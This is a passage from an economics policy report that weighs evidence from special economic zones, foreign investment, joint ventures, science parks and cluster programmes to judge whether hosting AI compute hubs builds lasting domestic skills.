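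- In Britain, Criscuolo and co-authors (2019) studied a programme of investment grants for firms. About half the gain in jobs and investment came from existing firms.
- In France, Givord, Rathelot and Sillard (2013) studied urban zones with tax exemptions. The extra jobs came mostly from new businesses and from businesses that had moved in.

IGC's summary cites another French study, which found a high cost from displacement, and American studies, which found that enterprise zones had no significant effect on the number of businesses. In Malaysia's Iskandar zone, opposite Singapore, developers built homes faster than employers created jobs.

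### Gains nearby

Wang's summary gives the clearest estimate of harm to neighbours. Zones in adjacent municipalities drew away 33 percent of a municipality's foreign investment per head, and Wang concludes that zones created more investment than they diverted. This conclusion follows if 33 percent is the combined effect of all the surrounding zones, as the wording suggests. If each surrounding zone had that effect, a zone with four neighbours of its own size would divert more investment than it created.

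Even on the favourable reading, the estimate concerns diversion within China and misses investment that might otherwise have gone to Thailand or Mexico.

At shorter distances, the evidence points to small gains rather than losses. Lu and colleagues found that ordinary villages in counties with a zone had about 7 percent more employment and 12 percent more output than they would otherwise have had. They found no clear effect on the villages' capital, productivity or wages. Alder and colleagues found that the areas around host cities grew too, but could not rule out losses in other prefectures, the larger districts into which China divides its provinces.

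*The birth of edge cities in China* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2017) found larger effects from 110 industrial parks in eight big cities. Firms within two kilometres of a park became 12 percent more productive and paid 6 percent higher wages. The parks are in or near some of China's richest cities, including Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, so it would be a mistake to expect as much from a site in the countryside.

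Zheng and colleagues also found that gains were larger around parks with better-educated workers, a larger share of foreign investment and a closer fit with the firms already there. Fit meant that the firms could supply one another, hire the same kinds of workers or use related knowledge. *The Birth of Edge Cities in China* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2015), an earlier version of the research, found that parks with fewer state-owned firms also did more for their neighbours. The parks differ in many ways, so these comparisons don't prove that adding graduates to a park would make it more useful to nearby firms. The results are consistent with the theory of absorptive capacity, which implies that firms gain more from a newcomer whose work they already partly understand.

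Fit is the most discouraging of these conditions for a compute hub. A campus built where electricity is plentiful may have no software firms or laboratories nearby. Users elsewhere in the country could still access it over the network if they get capacity.

Part of the gain around Chinese parks came from their workers' spending. Developers built more homes near the parks, and shops and restaurants opened. This local growth benefits residents but doesn't add to a country's technical ability, and a data centre with 150 staff would produce much less of it.

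### What domestic firms learned

Total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain, comes closest to measuring learning in these studies. It rises if firms learn better methods, but also if better firms move in or a zone's rules make everyone's work easier.

Lu and colleagues separated some of these causes by dividing the productivity gain in zone villages among firms that stayed, firms that arrived and firms that closed. Improvement within continuing firms contributed only about 0.1 percentage points, while more productive firms replaced less productive ones. The study's productivity data cover only 2004 to 2007, so gains from slower learning would not appear.

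Other estimates of productivity gains also have limits. Zheng and colleagues found that plants in parks were 25.7 percent more productive after the park opened, but that average includes newly arrived plants. Wang found that annual productivity growth in host municipalities rose by 1.6 percentage points, but did not separate foreign from domestic firms. Alder and colleagues found higher productivity in their full sample but no significant effect in the inland provinces, where their method best addresses the selection problem. According to them, a 2013 study by Schminke and Van Biesebroeck found that firms in zones exported more and produced more per worker, but were no more productive once the researchers accounted for which firms had chosen to locate there.

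The most direct evidence about skills from these studies is that the share of college graduates rose in cities with zones. But Alder and colleagues had census data for only three years, and graduates may have moved in from other cities.

Hussinger and Palladini looked at research and development (R&D) instead. They studied companies listed on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges between 2008 and 2021, with 109 companies in areas that became zones and 305 companies nearby. Their measure starts from Q, a company's market value divided by the book value of its assets. In simplified form:

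log Q ≈ γ × (R&D spending / total assets)

The coefficient γ measures how much investors value research. If γ were 5, a company that raised its research spending from 2 to 3 percent of its assets would be worth about 5 percent more. Hussinger and Palladini found that γ rose for companies in zones compared with companies nearby, especially for companies that already spent heavily on research. They conclude that zones strengthen the incentive to innovate and widen the gap between research-intensive companies and the rest.

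This evidence is useful because it concerns Chinese companies rather than foreign investors. But research spending followed the same trend in both groups, before and after the zones opened. Hussinger and Palladini welcome this because it means that a change in spending did not cause the change in γ, but it also means that the stronger incentive had not yet produced more research. They explain the delay by saying that research takes years to plan, while share prices react sooner. The higher γ may also reflect the zones' research subsidies and better tax credits, which would make a company's research more profitable even if its engineers had learned nothing new. Hussinger and Palladini also cite a 2021 study by Wu, Liu and Huang, which found that zones increased patent applications and citations.

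Researchers outside China have mostly studied outcomes other than learning. *Are special economic zones in emerging countries a catalyst for the growth...*, by Frick and Rodríguez-Pose, and Alkon's 2018 study of India's states examined gains outside the zones. A 2025 meta-analysis by Limosani and co-authors covers employment. A 2022 article by Frick and Rodríguez-Pose comes closer to learning by examining whether firms in zones buy from local suppliers, which may learn from demanding customers.

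None of the Chinese studies followed engineers from foreign to domestic employers, tested whether local staff could run the equipment without the foreign firm, or looked at a zone after its main foreign investors had left. Studies of foreign investment and joint ventures examine how domestic firms learn.

### Early zones and later ones

China's first four zones opened in 1980, when the country was only beginning to allow markets. Shenzhen, the best known, grew by 54 percent a year between 1980 and 1984, and in 1984 the four together received 26 percent of foreign investment in China. As Alder and colleagues describe, Beijing let officials in the zones try policies that were illegal elsewhere, and Shenzhen set up the country's first labour market. The zones were also close to Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, whose investors had family and trading ties with the region.

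Much of the benefit therefore came from lifting rules that had held back the whole economy. A country where companies can already hire freely, own property and import machinery has less to gain from a zone. Wang makes this argument about rich countries, and adds that outsiders could not easily compete away the benefits in China because labour and capital moved less freely there. In the United States and Europe, where labour and capital move easily, Wang expects zones to distort where firms locate more than they raise output.

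In China, Wang found that zones opened later brought smaller benefits and smaller wage increases than early ones, and distorted firms' choice of location more. Wang's explanation is that when investors can choose among hundreds of similar zones, investment in one is likely to come at the expense of another.

The way researchers compare zones may exaggerate this pattern. In a study of early and late adopters, places that already have zones can end up in the comparison group for places that get them later. If the early zones are still growing, as Alder and colleagues found they were for about ten years, the comparison understates the effect of a new zone. Hussinger and Palladini avoided this problem by making separate comparisons for zones opened in different years, but they did not test whether returns had fallen.

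Lu and colleagues found large gains from the 2006 zones, although the government had already opened about 890. This may not contradict Wang. A late zone can attract new factories that would otherwise have gone to an older zone in another province, and it would still look successful in local comparisons. Lu and colleagues also excluded places that had older zones, so their estimates apply to a place's first zone rather than a second.

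A compute hub built now is more like a late Chinese zone than like Shenzhen. Dozens of other governments are offering land, electricity and quick permits to the same few foreign tenants, who can choose between countries more easily than a Hong Kong toymaker could in 1980. The host can still fill its campus, but it will probably have to give away more to do so. The early zones are a better guide where a hub removes a serious obstacle. For example, if companies wait eight years for a grid connection, a district that can provide one in two years offers something that tax breaks can't replace.

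Shenzhen's greatest benefit to China may have been testing rules that Beijing later extended to the rest of the country. Difference-in-differences does not capture this benefit because it measures the gap between zones and other places, which shrinks when the other places adopt the same reforms. If a government learns from one compute zone how to connect data centres faster and then does the same for factories and hospitals everywhere, the zone's measured advantage disappears even though the whole country has gained.

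## Foreign firms, joint ventures and local suppliers: what domestic firms learned

The zone studies mostly counted factories, jobs and output. Other economists have tracked whether domestic firms become more productive when foreign companies arrive. The effect depends largely on the relationship between them. Domestic firms that compete with the foreign companies have often become less productive, while those that sell to them or own a share in them have usually become more productive.

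### Competitors

The best-known disappointing result comes from Venezuela. In *Do Domestic Firms Benefit from Direct Foreign Investment?*, Harrison and Aitken (1999) found that small factories with foreign shareholders were more productive, but factories without them became less productive as foreign investment grew, so the net gain was small. An earlier version of the paper covered more than 4,000 firms from 1975 through 1989.

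Their explanation is competition. Suppose a factory needs 20 workers regardless of output, plus one more for every 10 units it makes a day. At 1,000 units it employs 120 people, who make 8.3 units each. If a foreign rival takes 30 percent of its sales, it makes 700 units with 90 people, or 7.8 each. Its productivity falls by about 7 percent, even though its staff know as much as before.

A foreign cloud company that rents space in a hub and sells to local banks could do the same to a domestic hosting firm. A tenant that serves only users abroad would not, but it would also have little contact with local firms.

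### Suppliers

Javorcik (2004), in *Does Foreign Direct Investment Increase the Productivity of Domestic Firms?*, suggested that economists had looked for learning among foreign companies' competitors when it was more likely among their suppliers. A foreign company has good reason to keep its methods from competitors, for instance by paying higher wages so that staff don't leave. It has no such reason with suppliers, because it benefits when their parts improve. Javorcik describes a Czech maker of aluminium castings whose first multinational customer sent staff for two days a month to work on quality control. The firm then used the improvements on its other production lines and had fewer defects.

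Javorcik tested the idea on Lithuanian manufacturers between 1996 and 2000, using a survey that covered about 85 percent of output in each sector. The key measure is an industry's exposure to foreign customers:

exposure = sum over customer industries of (share of output sold to that industry × foreign share of that industry)

Javorcik measured a supplying industry's exposure to foreign firms by multiplying the share of its output sold to each customer industry by the foreign share of that industry, then adding the results. Suppose packaging firms sell 50 percent of their output to food companies and 30 percent to furniture makers, and foreign firms account for 40 percent of the food industry and 10 percent of furniture. Packaging then has an exposure of 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.23. An increase of one standard deviation, a measure of how widely exposure varied, was associated with 15 percent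 more output at each domestic supplier. Javorcik found no reliable gain for domestic firms that were in the same industry as the foreign firms or that bought from them.

Suppliers gained only from projects that foreign and domestic investors owned together, possibly because such projects more often bought their inputs locally. In a World Bank survey in neighbouring Latvia, over half of the partly foreign-owned companies did so, compared with 9 percent of the wholly foreign-owned ones.

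Exposure is a crude measure because most firms in an exposed industry may never sell to a foreign company. Alfaro-Ureña, Manelici and Vasquez (2021), in *The Effects of Joining Multinational Supply Chains*, found that in Costa Rica the industry-level measure predicted less than 1 percent of the actual links between firms. They could identify those links because Costa Rican firms must report every supplier and customer with whom they do more than about $4,200 of business a year.

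Between 2010 and 2015, 3,697 domestic firms in the study sold to a multinational for the first time. They had 17 workers on average, and their first-year sales to the multinational were about $62,400, or 19 percent of revenue. Alfaro-Ureña and colleagues compared them with firms in the same industry and province that first sold to a multinational in a different year or never did. Four years after the first sale, the new suppliers had 33 percent higher sales, 26 percent more workers and 4 to 9 percent higher productivity.

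The new suppliers had not been pulling ahead in the four years before they won their contracts, which suggests the contracts did not simply go to firms that were already improving. The results also held in a much smaller comparison of 31 deals in which the national trade agency had sent a shortlist of firms to a multinational. The firms that won these contracts did better than the shortlisted firms that lost.

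This study comes closest to testing whether skills survive a partner's departure. New suppliers kept their first multinational customer for 2.8 years on average, so many had probably lost it by the fourth year, but the gains were still there. By then their sales to other customers were 20 percent higher, although some of the new customers were also multinationals.

The details are less encouraging for hubs. Manufacturers gained most, and service firms gained about half as much. Only firms with an above-median first sale gained at all, and gains were larger for firms whose products were important to the buyer. Suppliers learned more from smaller foreign affiliates than from large ones. Firms whose first big sale was to the government, a large domestic company or an exporter did not show the same long-term gains, which weakens the argument that a ministry can build up an AI firm by being its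 anchor customer. In surveys, suppliers credited multinationals with advice and with pressure to meet a standard, and a ministry may not provide either.

By 2011, more than 100 researchers had estimated how foreign companies affect their local suppliers and customers, with widely varying results. *Estimating vertical spillovers from FDI* (Havranek and Irsova, 2011) pooled 3,626 of these estimates for foreign direct investment (FDI), in which a company owns or controls a business abroad. It found that flawed models had made the estimates too small, while journals had favoured large ones. After correction for both, the average gain was substantial for suppliers and small for firms that buy from foreign companies. Gains were larger in countries open to trade and when the foreign investors had only a slight technological lead. This fits the theory of absorptive capacity, which holds that firms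 need related knowledge to learn from others. It also suggests that a country with few AI engineers may gain less from hosting the world's most advanced AI companies.

Gorodnichenko, Svejnar and Terrell, in *When Does FDI Have Positive Spillovers*, found the same pattern in 17 formerly communist economies between 2002 and 2005. Suppliers gained consistently, but competitors and customers did not.

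The weak result for customers matters because a hub's domestic users are its customers, and cheap access for them may be its main benefit. But these studies mostly concern inputs such as steel or machine parts, which a factory can use without learning much. A laboratory that rents processors to train its own model has to learn how to do it. One that only sends requests to a foreign company's finished model is much more like a factory buying steel.

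### Joint-venture partners

A joint venture is a new company that a foreign firm and a domestic one own together. China long required foreign investors in many industries to form one, expecting the foreign partner to bring its technology. *International Joint Ventures and Internal Technology Transfer vs. External Technology Spillovers* (Jiang, Keller and colleagues, 2018) matches the government's list of joint ventures to records of manufacturing firms and patents from 1998 to 2007. The sample has about 17,900 Chinese partner firms and 115,700 other firms.

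Foreign investors chose their partners carefully. Partner firms had twice as many employees as the others and applied for more than three times as many patents. Jiang and colleagues therefore used difference-in-differences. In simplified form:

outcome of firm i in year t = β × (1 if firm i is a partner and its venture has started, otherwise 0) + a fixed level for each firm + a fixed effect for each year + controls

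β measures how much more a domestic partner improved after its venture began than non-partners did over the same years. The study found gains in both productivity and innovation, generally largest when the foreign partner was American, German or British. NBER's *The Spillover Effects of International Joint Ventures in China*, a summary of the research, reports that American partners roughly doubled the productivity gains.

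Suppliers to the joint ventures in China gained, as suppliers had in Lithuania. Other Chinese firms in the same industry also gained, unlike in Lithuania or Venezuela. A joint venture may pass more knowledge to domestic firms than a wholly owned factory does, because the domestic partner sees its designs, and its staff can move to other local firms. China's market was also growing quickly, so newcomers may have taken fewer customers from domestic firms. Chinese firms whose only link to the ventures was being in the same region gained less.

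*Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2025) examines what Chinese carmakers learned from joint ventures with foreign carmakers. Several Chinese companies co-owned such a venture while also making cars under their own brands. If they learned from the venture, their own cars should have improved where the venture's cars were strong. For example, a company whose venture built reliable engines but poor air conditioning should have made better engines. The study used buyers' reports of faults in nine areas during the first 90 days of ownership.

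They did find that the companies' own cars came to share the strengths of their joint ventures' cars. To test whether this was chance, they randomly reassigned car models to ventures 300 times, and an effect as large appeared in about 3 percent of the trials. But ownership ties accounted for only 8.3 percent of the quality improvement in these companies' own cars between 2001 and 2014, beyond what Chinese carmakers without such ties achieved. An earlier summary by Bai and colleagues concludes that firms could learn without the joint-venture rule and that the rule was not the main cause of the improvement.

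Much of the learning came through employees and shared parts suppliers. Bai and colleagues found about 4,100 people on LinkedIn who had moved between car companies in China, 617 of whom went from a joint venture to a domestic firm.

Across the five studies, domestic firms learned mainly by supplying foreign companies, owning ventures with them or hiring their staff, and much less by being near them. The gains around Chinese industrial parks fit this pattern, because they were larger where neighbouring firms could supply the park or hire the same kinds of workers as the park.

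### What a hub buys locally

A foreign tenant, or the operator acting for it, buys very different things inside and outside the host country.

| Input | Usual source | What local firms or staff could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Land, water and electricity | Local | Little, apart from how to connect and manage very large loads |
| Construction and electrical fitting | Local contractors, often under a foreign lead firm | Building to data-centre standards, which other customers also want |
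| Transformers, generators and cooling equipment | Mixed | Maintenance, and manufacturing if the country already has the industry |
| Site maintenance and security | Local | Running a building that must not lose power |
| Accelerators, servers and networking | Imported | Replacing faulty parts |
| Cluster and cloud software | Imported, and sometimes run from abroad | A great deal if local staff administer it |
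| Models | A foreign developer, or a free download | How to adapt a model, if the weights are open |

The hypothetical 100-megawatt hub from the theory section would spend about $53 million a year on electricity if it ran at full power and paid $60 per megawatt-hour. If local contractors did half of the $1.6 billion of building and power work, that would add $40 million a year over twenty years, and local wages would add $15 million. In total, about $108 million of the roughly $628 million annual cost, including depreciation, would stay in the country. That is about 17 percent, half of it spent on electricity.

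Contractors who install cooling systems or maintain generators might do as well as Costa Rica's service firms. Alfaro-Ureña and colleagues left construction firms out of their main sample but report that including them does not change the results.

Of the five settings, China's car industry before 1994 is the closest match for the computing itself. Bai and colleagues write in their historical appendix that the early joint ventures did almost nothing but assemble imported "knockdown kits", which contained every part of a car. China charged tariffs of at least 180 percent on finished passenger cars and less on parts, so foreign companies could profit by selling kits for outdated models. Little technology reached the Chinese partners, although they owned at least half of each venture.

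In 1994 the Chinese government prohibited the assembly of cars from kits, encouraged the use of local parts, required joint ventures to set up research centres and capped the foreign share at 50 percent. An AI hub full of imported racks is at a stage similar to kit assembly. Chinese parts makers could learn to produce bumpers and then gearboxes, but few host countries could progress in the same way because hardly any has a firm that could begin to make an advanced accelerator.

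### Running a large cluster as a scarce skill

Supporters of hubs can reply that the learning comes from operating large clusters rather than from the hardware itself. Few people can keep tens of thousands of chips working on one job. Chips fail during training, and a slow network link can hold up thousands of chips. Engineers have to find the fault, restart the run from a saved copy and schedule competing jobs so that expensive machines don't sit idle. People learn this mostly by doing it on large clusters, which few employers own.

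The car study supports this argument, since people carried skills from the joint ventures to domestic firms. A hub can also matter with only a few such people. If 30 of its 150 staff run the cluster and 15 percent of those 30 leave each year, about 22 experienced engineers will have left after five years, enough to start a company or run a national research cluster.

But those 30 jobs have to be in the country. A foreign operator can manage the software from its own headquarters and employ only technicians, electricians and guards on site, and a tenant that brings its own engineers may not let anyone else see how its training runs work. Microsoft, for example, operates infrastructure that G42 owns, so hosting or owning a cluster doesn't guarantee that local engineers get practice running it. A smaller cluster that a domestic university or company runs itself could well train more people than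 a very large one run from abroad, although they would not see the faults that appear only at the largest scale.

### The cost of requiring technology transfer

A government could require foreign companies to train local engineers or take a domestic partner, as China did, but companies may respond by bringing older technology or investing elsewhere. Bai and colleagues explain that limiting foreign carmakers to less than half ownership while also demanding technology from them might have kept them out of China altogether.

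Such rules can also break trade commitments. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules forbid governments from making market access conditional on technology transfer. When China joined in 2001, it dropped the joint-venture requirement for many activities. Joint ventures fell from 63 percent of foreign direct investment in 1997 to about 21 percent in 2012, according to Jiang and colleagues, while wholly foreign-owned companies rose from 36 to 77 percent. American officials still complained about forced joint ventures in 2018, and the dispute helped start the trade war between the two countries.

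Jiang and colleagues found that Chinese firms outside the joint ventures learned more from those in their industry after China joined the WTO in 2001. They suggest that foreign companies shared more technology because membership made China's rules more predictable and theft less likely. Other reforms may have contributed, and the companies that still chose joint ventures may have been those most willing to share. Even so, the finding is evidence against the idea that stricter requirements always bring more learning.

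Foreign politics can also end a partnership that both companies want. The Chinese equipment maker Huawei and the American security-software company Symantec formed a joint venture in 2007, with Symantec contributing software licences. It dissolved in 2012, largely because Symantec feared that its ties to Huawei would hurt its standing with the American government. A partnership built on export-controlled chips is more exposed to this risk.

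China could make demands of foreign carmakers because they badly wanted to sell to its population. A smaller host with spare electricity can instead pay for what it wants, for example by covering the salaries of local engineers on the foreign operator's team. Costa Rica's trade agency takes a gentler approach that doesn't force anyone to share anything. Its staff visit domestic firms, score them on what multinationals look for and send the best candidates to any multinational that needs a supplier. However, the programme arranges only about 1 percent of the country's links between multinationals and local suppliers.

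## Science parks and cluster policies: firm-level evaluations

Some governments try to create the close working relationships that help firms learn from one another. A science park brings technology firms together on one site, often near a university, and its managers help them start, grow and find partners. A cluster policy pays firms, laboratories and universities to cooperate without asking them to move. It targets clusters, which are groups of related firms and institutions already close to one another.

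Parks and clusters are useful comparisons for a compute hub because governments pay for them mainly to build skills rather than to create jobs. The studies also record which firms received help and which gained, so they offer evidence on whether public money spreads opportunity or strengthens firms that were already ahead. They offer little evidence on control because few follow firms after the support ends or a foreign partner leaves.

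### What parks do for their tenants

Researchers have disagreed about science parks for decades. Albahari, Barge-Gil and colleagues (2022) reviewed 221 papers in *The effect of science and technology parks on tenant firms* and attributed much of the disagreement to sample size. They found 38 studies that measured effects on tenants, which together contained 148 estimates. About 62 percent of the estimates were positive and statistically significant, three were significantly negative, and the rest were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

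The median study had just 134 park firms. Studies with fewer than 50 were more likely than not to miss a positive effect, while those with more than 800 found one over 80 percent of the time. An invented example shows why. Suppose parks raise sales by 10 percent, and sales growth varies between firms with a standard deviation of 50 percentage points. If a study compares n park firms with n others, its standard error, the typical size of its random error, is

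50 × √(2 / n) percentage points.

With 50 firms in each group, the standard error is 10 points, as large as the effect, and the study would miss a real gain of that size about three times in four. Increasing each group to 800 firms cuts the standard error to 2.5 points, and the study would almost never miss the gain.

Albahari and colleagues conclude that many of the disappointing results come from small samples. This is plausible, but larger samples also detect bias more reliably. Parks choose firms with good prospects, and if those firms would have grown faster anyway, a study of 800 of them is more likely to find an effect than a study of 50. The review checked for this and found that the 30 estimates from methods that deal with selection were no less likely to be positive than the others, which is reassuring, although 30 is a small number. The review also counted significant results without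 averaging their size, so it supports the claim that parks help their tenants but doesn't show by how much.

Parks raised firms' research effort more consistently than their results. Most studies of research spending found that tenants spent more than similar firms elsewhere, and most found closer links with universities. Fewer than half of those that counted patents found that tenants filed more, and the review found no clear evidence of higher profits. Two studies examined whether tenants worked with one another, and both found that they were more likely to work with organisations outside the park. This casts doubt on the idea that a local firm will learn from an AI company just by sharing a campus with it.

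How much a firm gains from a science park depends heavily on its own research. According to the review, Vásquez-Urriago and co-authors found that Spanish firms that did no research gained nothing from being in a park, while firms with even a modest research effort gained a lot. This fits the theory of absorptive capacity. Some studies also found larger gains for small firms and for firms in regions with less advanced technology. The regional result is encouraging for countries with few technology firms, but it comes from Spain and Italy, where weaker regions share laws, universities and customers with stronger ones.

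A park's university may push firms towards science and away from sales. *Technology Parks versus Science Parks* (Albahari, Pérez-Canto and colleagues, 2013) used a 2009 survey of 849 firms in 25 Spanish parks. Tenants filed more patent applications the more involved a university was in their park. But firms in parks that a university mostly owned earned about 70 percent less per employee from products new to the market than firms in parks with no university. There was no robust evidence that these firms cooperated more with universities. The survey covers a single year, and the gap in sales appears only after the analysis allows for each park's age and size. Science-minded firms may also simply prefer university parks. Still, a government that wants its hub to produce companies should not assume that a university partner will make this happen.

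### Gains and displacement in Shenzhen

Nearly all studies of science parks measure what happened to the tenants, but a finance ministry also needs to know what other firms lost. Koster, Cheng and colleagues (2016), in *Place-based Policies, Firm Productivity and Displacement Effects*, tried to measure both in Shenzhen, which had fifteen science parks by 2007. Tenants there could get research subsidies worth 3 to 10 percent of their sales, exemptions from land fees and quicker dealings with officials.

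Koster and colleagues used data on 9,345 manufacturing firms between 1998 and 2007. They compared firms inside a park with firms within 2.5 kilometres of its boundary, and each firm with itself before the park opened. Tenants produced roughly 15 to 25 percent more from the same labour and capital, and paid 10 to 15 percent higher wages.

Tenants also hired more people, some of whom would otherwise have worked elsewhere. Koster and colleagues estimated the cost of this displacement with a formula. In simplified form:

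net gain = productivity gain − (labour's share of output × growth in staff) − (capital's share of output × growth in capital)

For firms that stayed at the same address, productivity rose by 17.9 percent and staff by 11.6 percent. Labour's share was 0.58, and capital hardly changed. Displacement therefore reduced output by 0.58 × 11.6 = 6.7 percent, more than a third of the productivity gain, leaving a net gain of between 11 and 12 percent. The margin of error includes zero. The calculation also omits what the government spent on the parks, a figure that is not public.

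The main estimates average over firms with all types of owners, so even the gross gain cannot show how much mainland Chinese firms learned. Investors from Hong Kong, Taiwan and Macau owned 42 percent of the firms in the parks, and other foreign investors owned 18 percent. Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, was one of the largest firms in the data.

### Hsinchu: the laboratory before the park

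The standard success story is Hsinchu in Taiwan. In 1973 the Taiwanese government founded the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), a public laboratory, to help the economy move from light industry into high technology. In 1976 ITRI licensed chip-making technology from RCA, an American electronics company, and sent engineers there to learn it. They returned to run a pilot factory. The Hsinchu Science-based Industrial Park opened in 1980 around the laboratory, close to two universities strong in engineering.

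Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) was spun off from ITRI in 1987. Its founder, Morris Chang, had spent most of his career at the American chipmaker Texas Instruments before he came to run ITRI. The Dutch electronics company Philips took a little over a quarter of the shares and contributed technology, while the government and Taiwanese investors held the rest. Philips sold its last shares in 2008. By then TSMC was the world's leading contract chipmaker, and it now makes Nvidia's most advanced processors.

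Taiwan is one of the clearest cases of durable capability in economic history, because the skills stayed after the foreign partners left. The order of events matters for anyone who wants to repeat it, since Taiwan had a laboratory, a licence and trained engineers before it had a park. The licence also let local engineers run the whole process themselves, which a contract to host someone else's servers does not do.

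The park's own effect is harder to measure. Its most likely contribution was keeping people close together. Engineers returning from Silicon Valley could find several employers and a supply of graduates in one place, and could start a company without leaving their contacts. Fukugawa and Chang (2025) report in *Science Parks in Taiwan and Their Value-Adding Contributions* that Hsinchu firms' share of Taiwan's private research spending rose from 4.8 percent in 1990 to 20.9 percent in 2003. This rise does not show how much research the park caused. Under the rules in force until 2018, tenants had to spend at least twice the manufacturing average on research relative to their size, so the park was bound to collect firms that did a lot of it.

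Fukugawa and Chang describe two older studies that give a mixed picture. Lin (1997) argued that Hsinchu's network of cooperating firms was unplanned and grew out of companies' commercial research. Yang and co-authors (2009) found that the park's tenants got more from each unit of research spending than outside firms did. They also found that spin-offs founded by ITRI researchers or Silicon Valley returnees did better than other firms in general, but not inside Hsinchu. They attribute this to neighbouring firms catching up by learning from the spin-offs, which would mean the park produced strong spillovers. But the same pattern would appear if the neighbouring firms were unusually good for other reasons.

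Taiwan then built parks in the south (1996) and the centre (2003). Hsinchu's revenue has covered 97 to 123 percent of its costs, compared with 95 percent for the central park and only 36 to 67 percent for the southern park. The southern park's goals included regional balance, so its weak finances don't make it a failure, but repeating the policy evidently did not reproduce Hsinchu's returns.

Fukugawa and Chang evaluated all three parks with data on listed companies from 2002 to 2023. Firms choose whether to apply to a park and parks choose whom to admit, so they weighted the firms to make tenants and outside firms more alike. They estimated each firm's chance of being in a park from its research spending, size, region and industry, then gave more weight to tenants with a low chance and outside firms with a high one. A tenant with a 20 percent chance counts 1 / 0.2 = 5 times, and an outside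 firm with the same chance counts 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times. They then used difference-in-differences with firms that never entered a park as the comparison group, which avoids the bias that can arise in comparisons of early and late zones.

After entering a park, firms spent more on research, employed more people with doctorates, became more productive and owned patents that scored higher on a 27-factor quality index. The evidence is strongest for research spending and weakest for doctoral staff and patents. Patent quality did not rise in the two newer parks. Firms with fewer than 200 employees became more productive but did not hire significantly more doctoral staff.

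The direction of these effects is credible, but their sizes are not usable. Read literally, the estimate for research spending implies a 28-fold increase, and the estimate for patents implies a rise of 42 points on an index that averages 50. Fukugawa and Chang describe the productivity gain as 1.2 percent, but their measure is logarithmic, so a gain of 1.2 would mean that productivity more than tripled.

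The study also doesn't show how Hsinchu became a successful park. Difference-in-differences needs data from before a firm moved in, so Fukugawa and Chang dropped the firms that entered before 2002, about a fifth of all tenants, including TSMC. The results show that successful parks can help established companies that join them later, but a government with no such park is in a different position. In China, where the central government encouraged a boom in park building, Yang and Lee (2021) found that parks' research efficiency fell after 2011. They estimated that it would have been much higher without the boom, according to Fukugawa and Chang's summary.

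### Bavaria: paying firms to cooperate

In 1999 the German state of Bavaria committed €1.45 billion to a programme that linked companies, public laboratories and investors across the state. It supported five technologies: life sciences, information and communication technology, new materials, environmental technology and mechatronics, which combines mechanical and electronic engineering. Other German states did not introduce state-wide programmes until 2001, so economists could compare Bavaria with them over two years.

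Falck, Heblich and Kipar (2008), in *The Extension of Clusters*, followed 270 manufacturers from 1996 to 2001, using a yearly survey that asked whether they had introduced a new product or process. Of these firms, 46 were in Bavaria and in the industries that the Bavarian programme supported. The programme raised their likelihood of innovating in a given year by 4 to 7 percentage points. The gain was larger and more certain for innovations that had required research spending than for innovations in general.

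Large firms gained the most. The likelihood of innovations that required research rose by about 12 points among firms with more than 500 employees and by about 5 points among smaller ones. This finding is fragile because only 41 of the 270 firms were that large and, if they were spread evenly, about seven were in the supported Bavarian group.

With only one treated state, it is also hard to rule out coincidence. The internet boom was at its height in 1999, and if it helped technology firms around Munich more than those elsewhere, the estimated effect of the programme would include that difference. The published version, *Industrial innovation* (Falck, Heblich and Kipar, 2010), added a comparison with Bavarian industries that the programme did not support. Suppose the share of innovating firms rose by 8 points in Bavaria's supported industries and by 2 points in the same industries elsewhere,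 so that the ordinary estimate is 6 points. If Bavaria's unsupported industries also beat the same industries elsewhere by 2 points, something else was helping the whole state, and the better estimate is 6 − 2 = 4. In the study, this method gave a gain of 4.6 to 5.7 points. The method removes the effect of a boom that helped all of Bavaria, but the estimate could still include the effect of one that helped only its technology firms.

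The published version also reports that firms in the supported industries innovated more while cutting their research spending by 19.4 percent on average. They cooperated more with public research institutes and found it easier to get outside expertise and suitable research staff. Firms may have stopped duplicating work that a shared laboratory could do better, which would be a real saving, or they may have let taxpayers pay for research they would have done anyway. Either way, they may have lost some absorptive capacity, but the data end too early to show whether they did.

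The same issue applies to compute. A startup that uses a public cluster instead of renting from a cloud company may innovate more and spend less, and a government would call that a success. But those gains would not show whether the startup could manage if the cluster closed.

### France: a programme for declining firms and one for strong firms

France ran two very different cluster policies. The first, begun in 1999, funded "local productive systems", groups of firms in the same industry and area, hoping to reproduce the cooperation among small manufacturers in Italy's industrial districts. *Public support to clusters* (Martin, Mayer and Mayneris, 2010) compared 483 member firms with other manufacturers between 1996 and 2004. The policy was meant to promote efficiency, but the firms it reached were in lagging regions and declining industries, and their productivity was falling relative to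 that of other firms. The subsidy did not reverse this decline. Martin and colleagues also found no robust effect on employment or exports, and no significant effect on firms' survival.

The subsidies were probably too small to have much effect. They averaged around €37,500, paid to the organisation that ran each group. Fifty-seven of the groups supplied lists with 3,233 member firms, which works out at roughly €660 a firm. Even a generous programme would have had limited room to help. Martin and colleagues cite estimates that doubling the size of a cluster raises productivity by only 3 to 8 percent, and their own earlier work suggests that French firms already take much of this gain into account when they choose where to locate.

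The second policy, the "competitiveness clusters", was far larger. It cost about €500 million a year from 2006 and eventually covered 71 clusters, or about €7 million a year for each. Fontagné, Koenig and colleagues (2012), in *Cluster policies and firm selection*, examined which places and firms got in. In 2005 the government chose among 105 applications, and firms then decided whether to join the chosen clusters. The government picked places whose firms had been exporting more than others in the same industry, and within those places the firms that joined were more productive and exported more than those that stayed out. The data come from before the policy began, so the policy cannot have caused these differences.

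The paperwork may have contributed, since firms had to apply for research grants and accept monitoring if they won, which is easier for a company with staff to spare. Fontagné and colleagues don't conclude that the government should have chosen differently. A strong firm may use the money better, or it might have done the research without it.

Mar and Massard (2019), in *Animate the cluster or subsidize collaborative R&D?*, studied what the policy did for small and medium-sized firms between 2005 and 2012. Firms could join a cluster, which gave them networking events, advice and shared services. They could also take part in a subsidised joint research project, whether or not they were members. This produced four groups, which Mar and Massard compared with one another after matching firms with similar characteristics:

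| | Subsidised research project | No subsidised project |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster member | Largest gains in research and jobs | Clear gains, larger than from a project alone |
| Not a member | Smaller gains | Comparison group |

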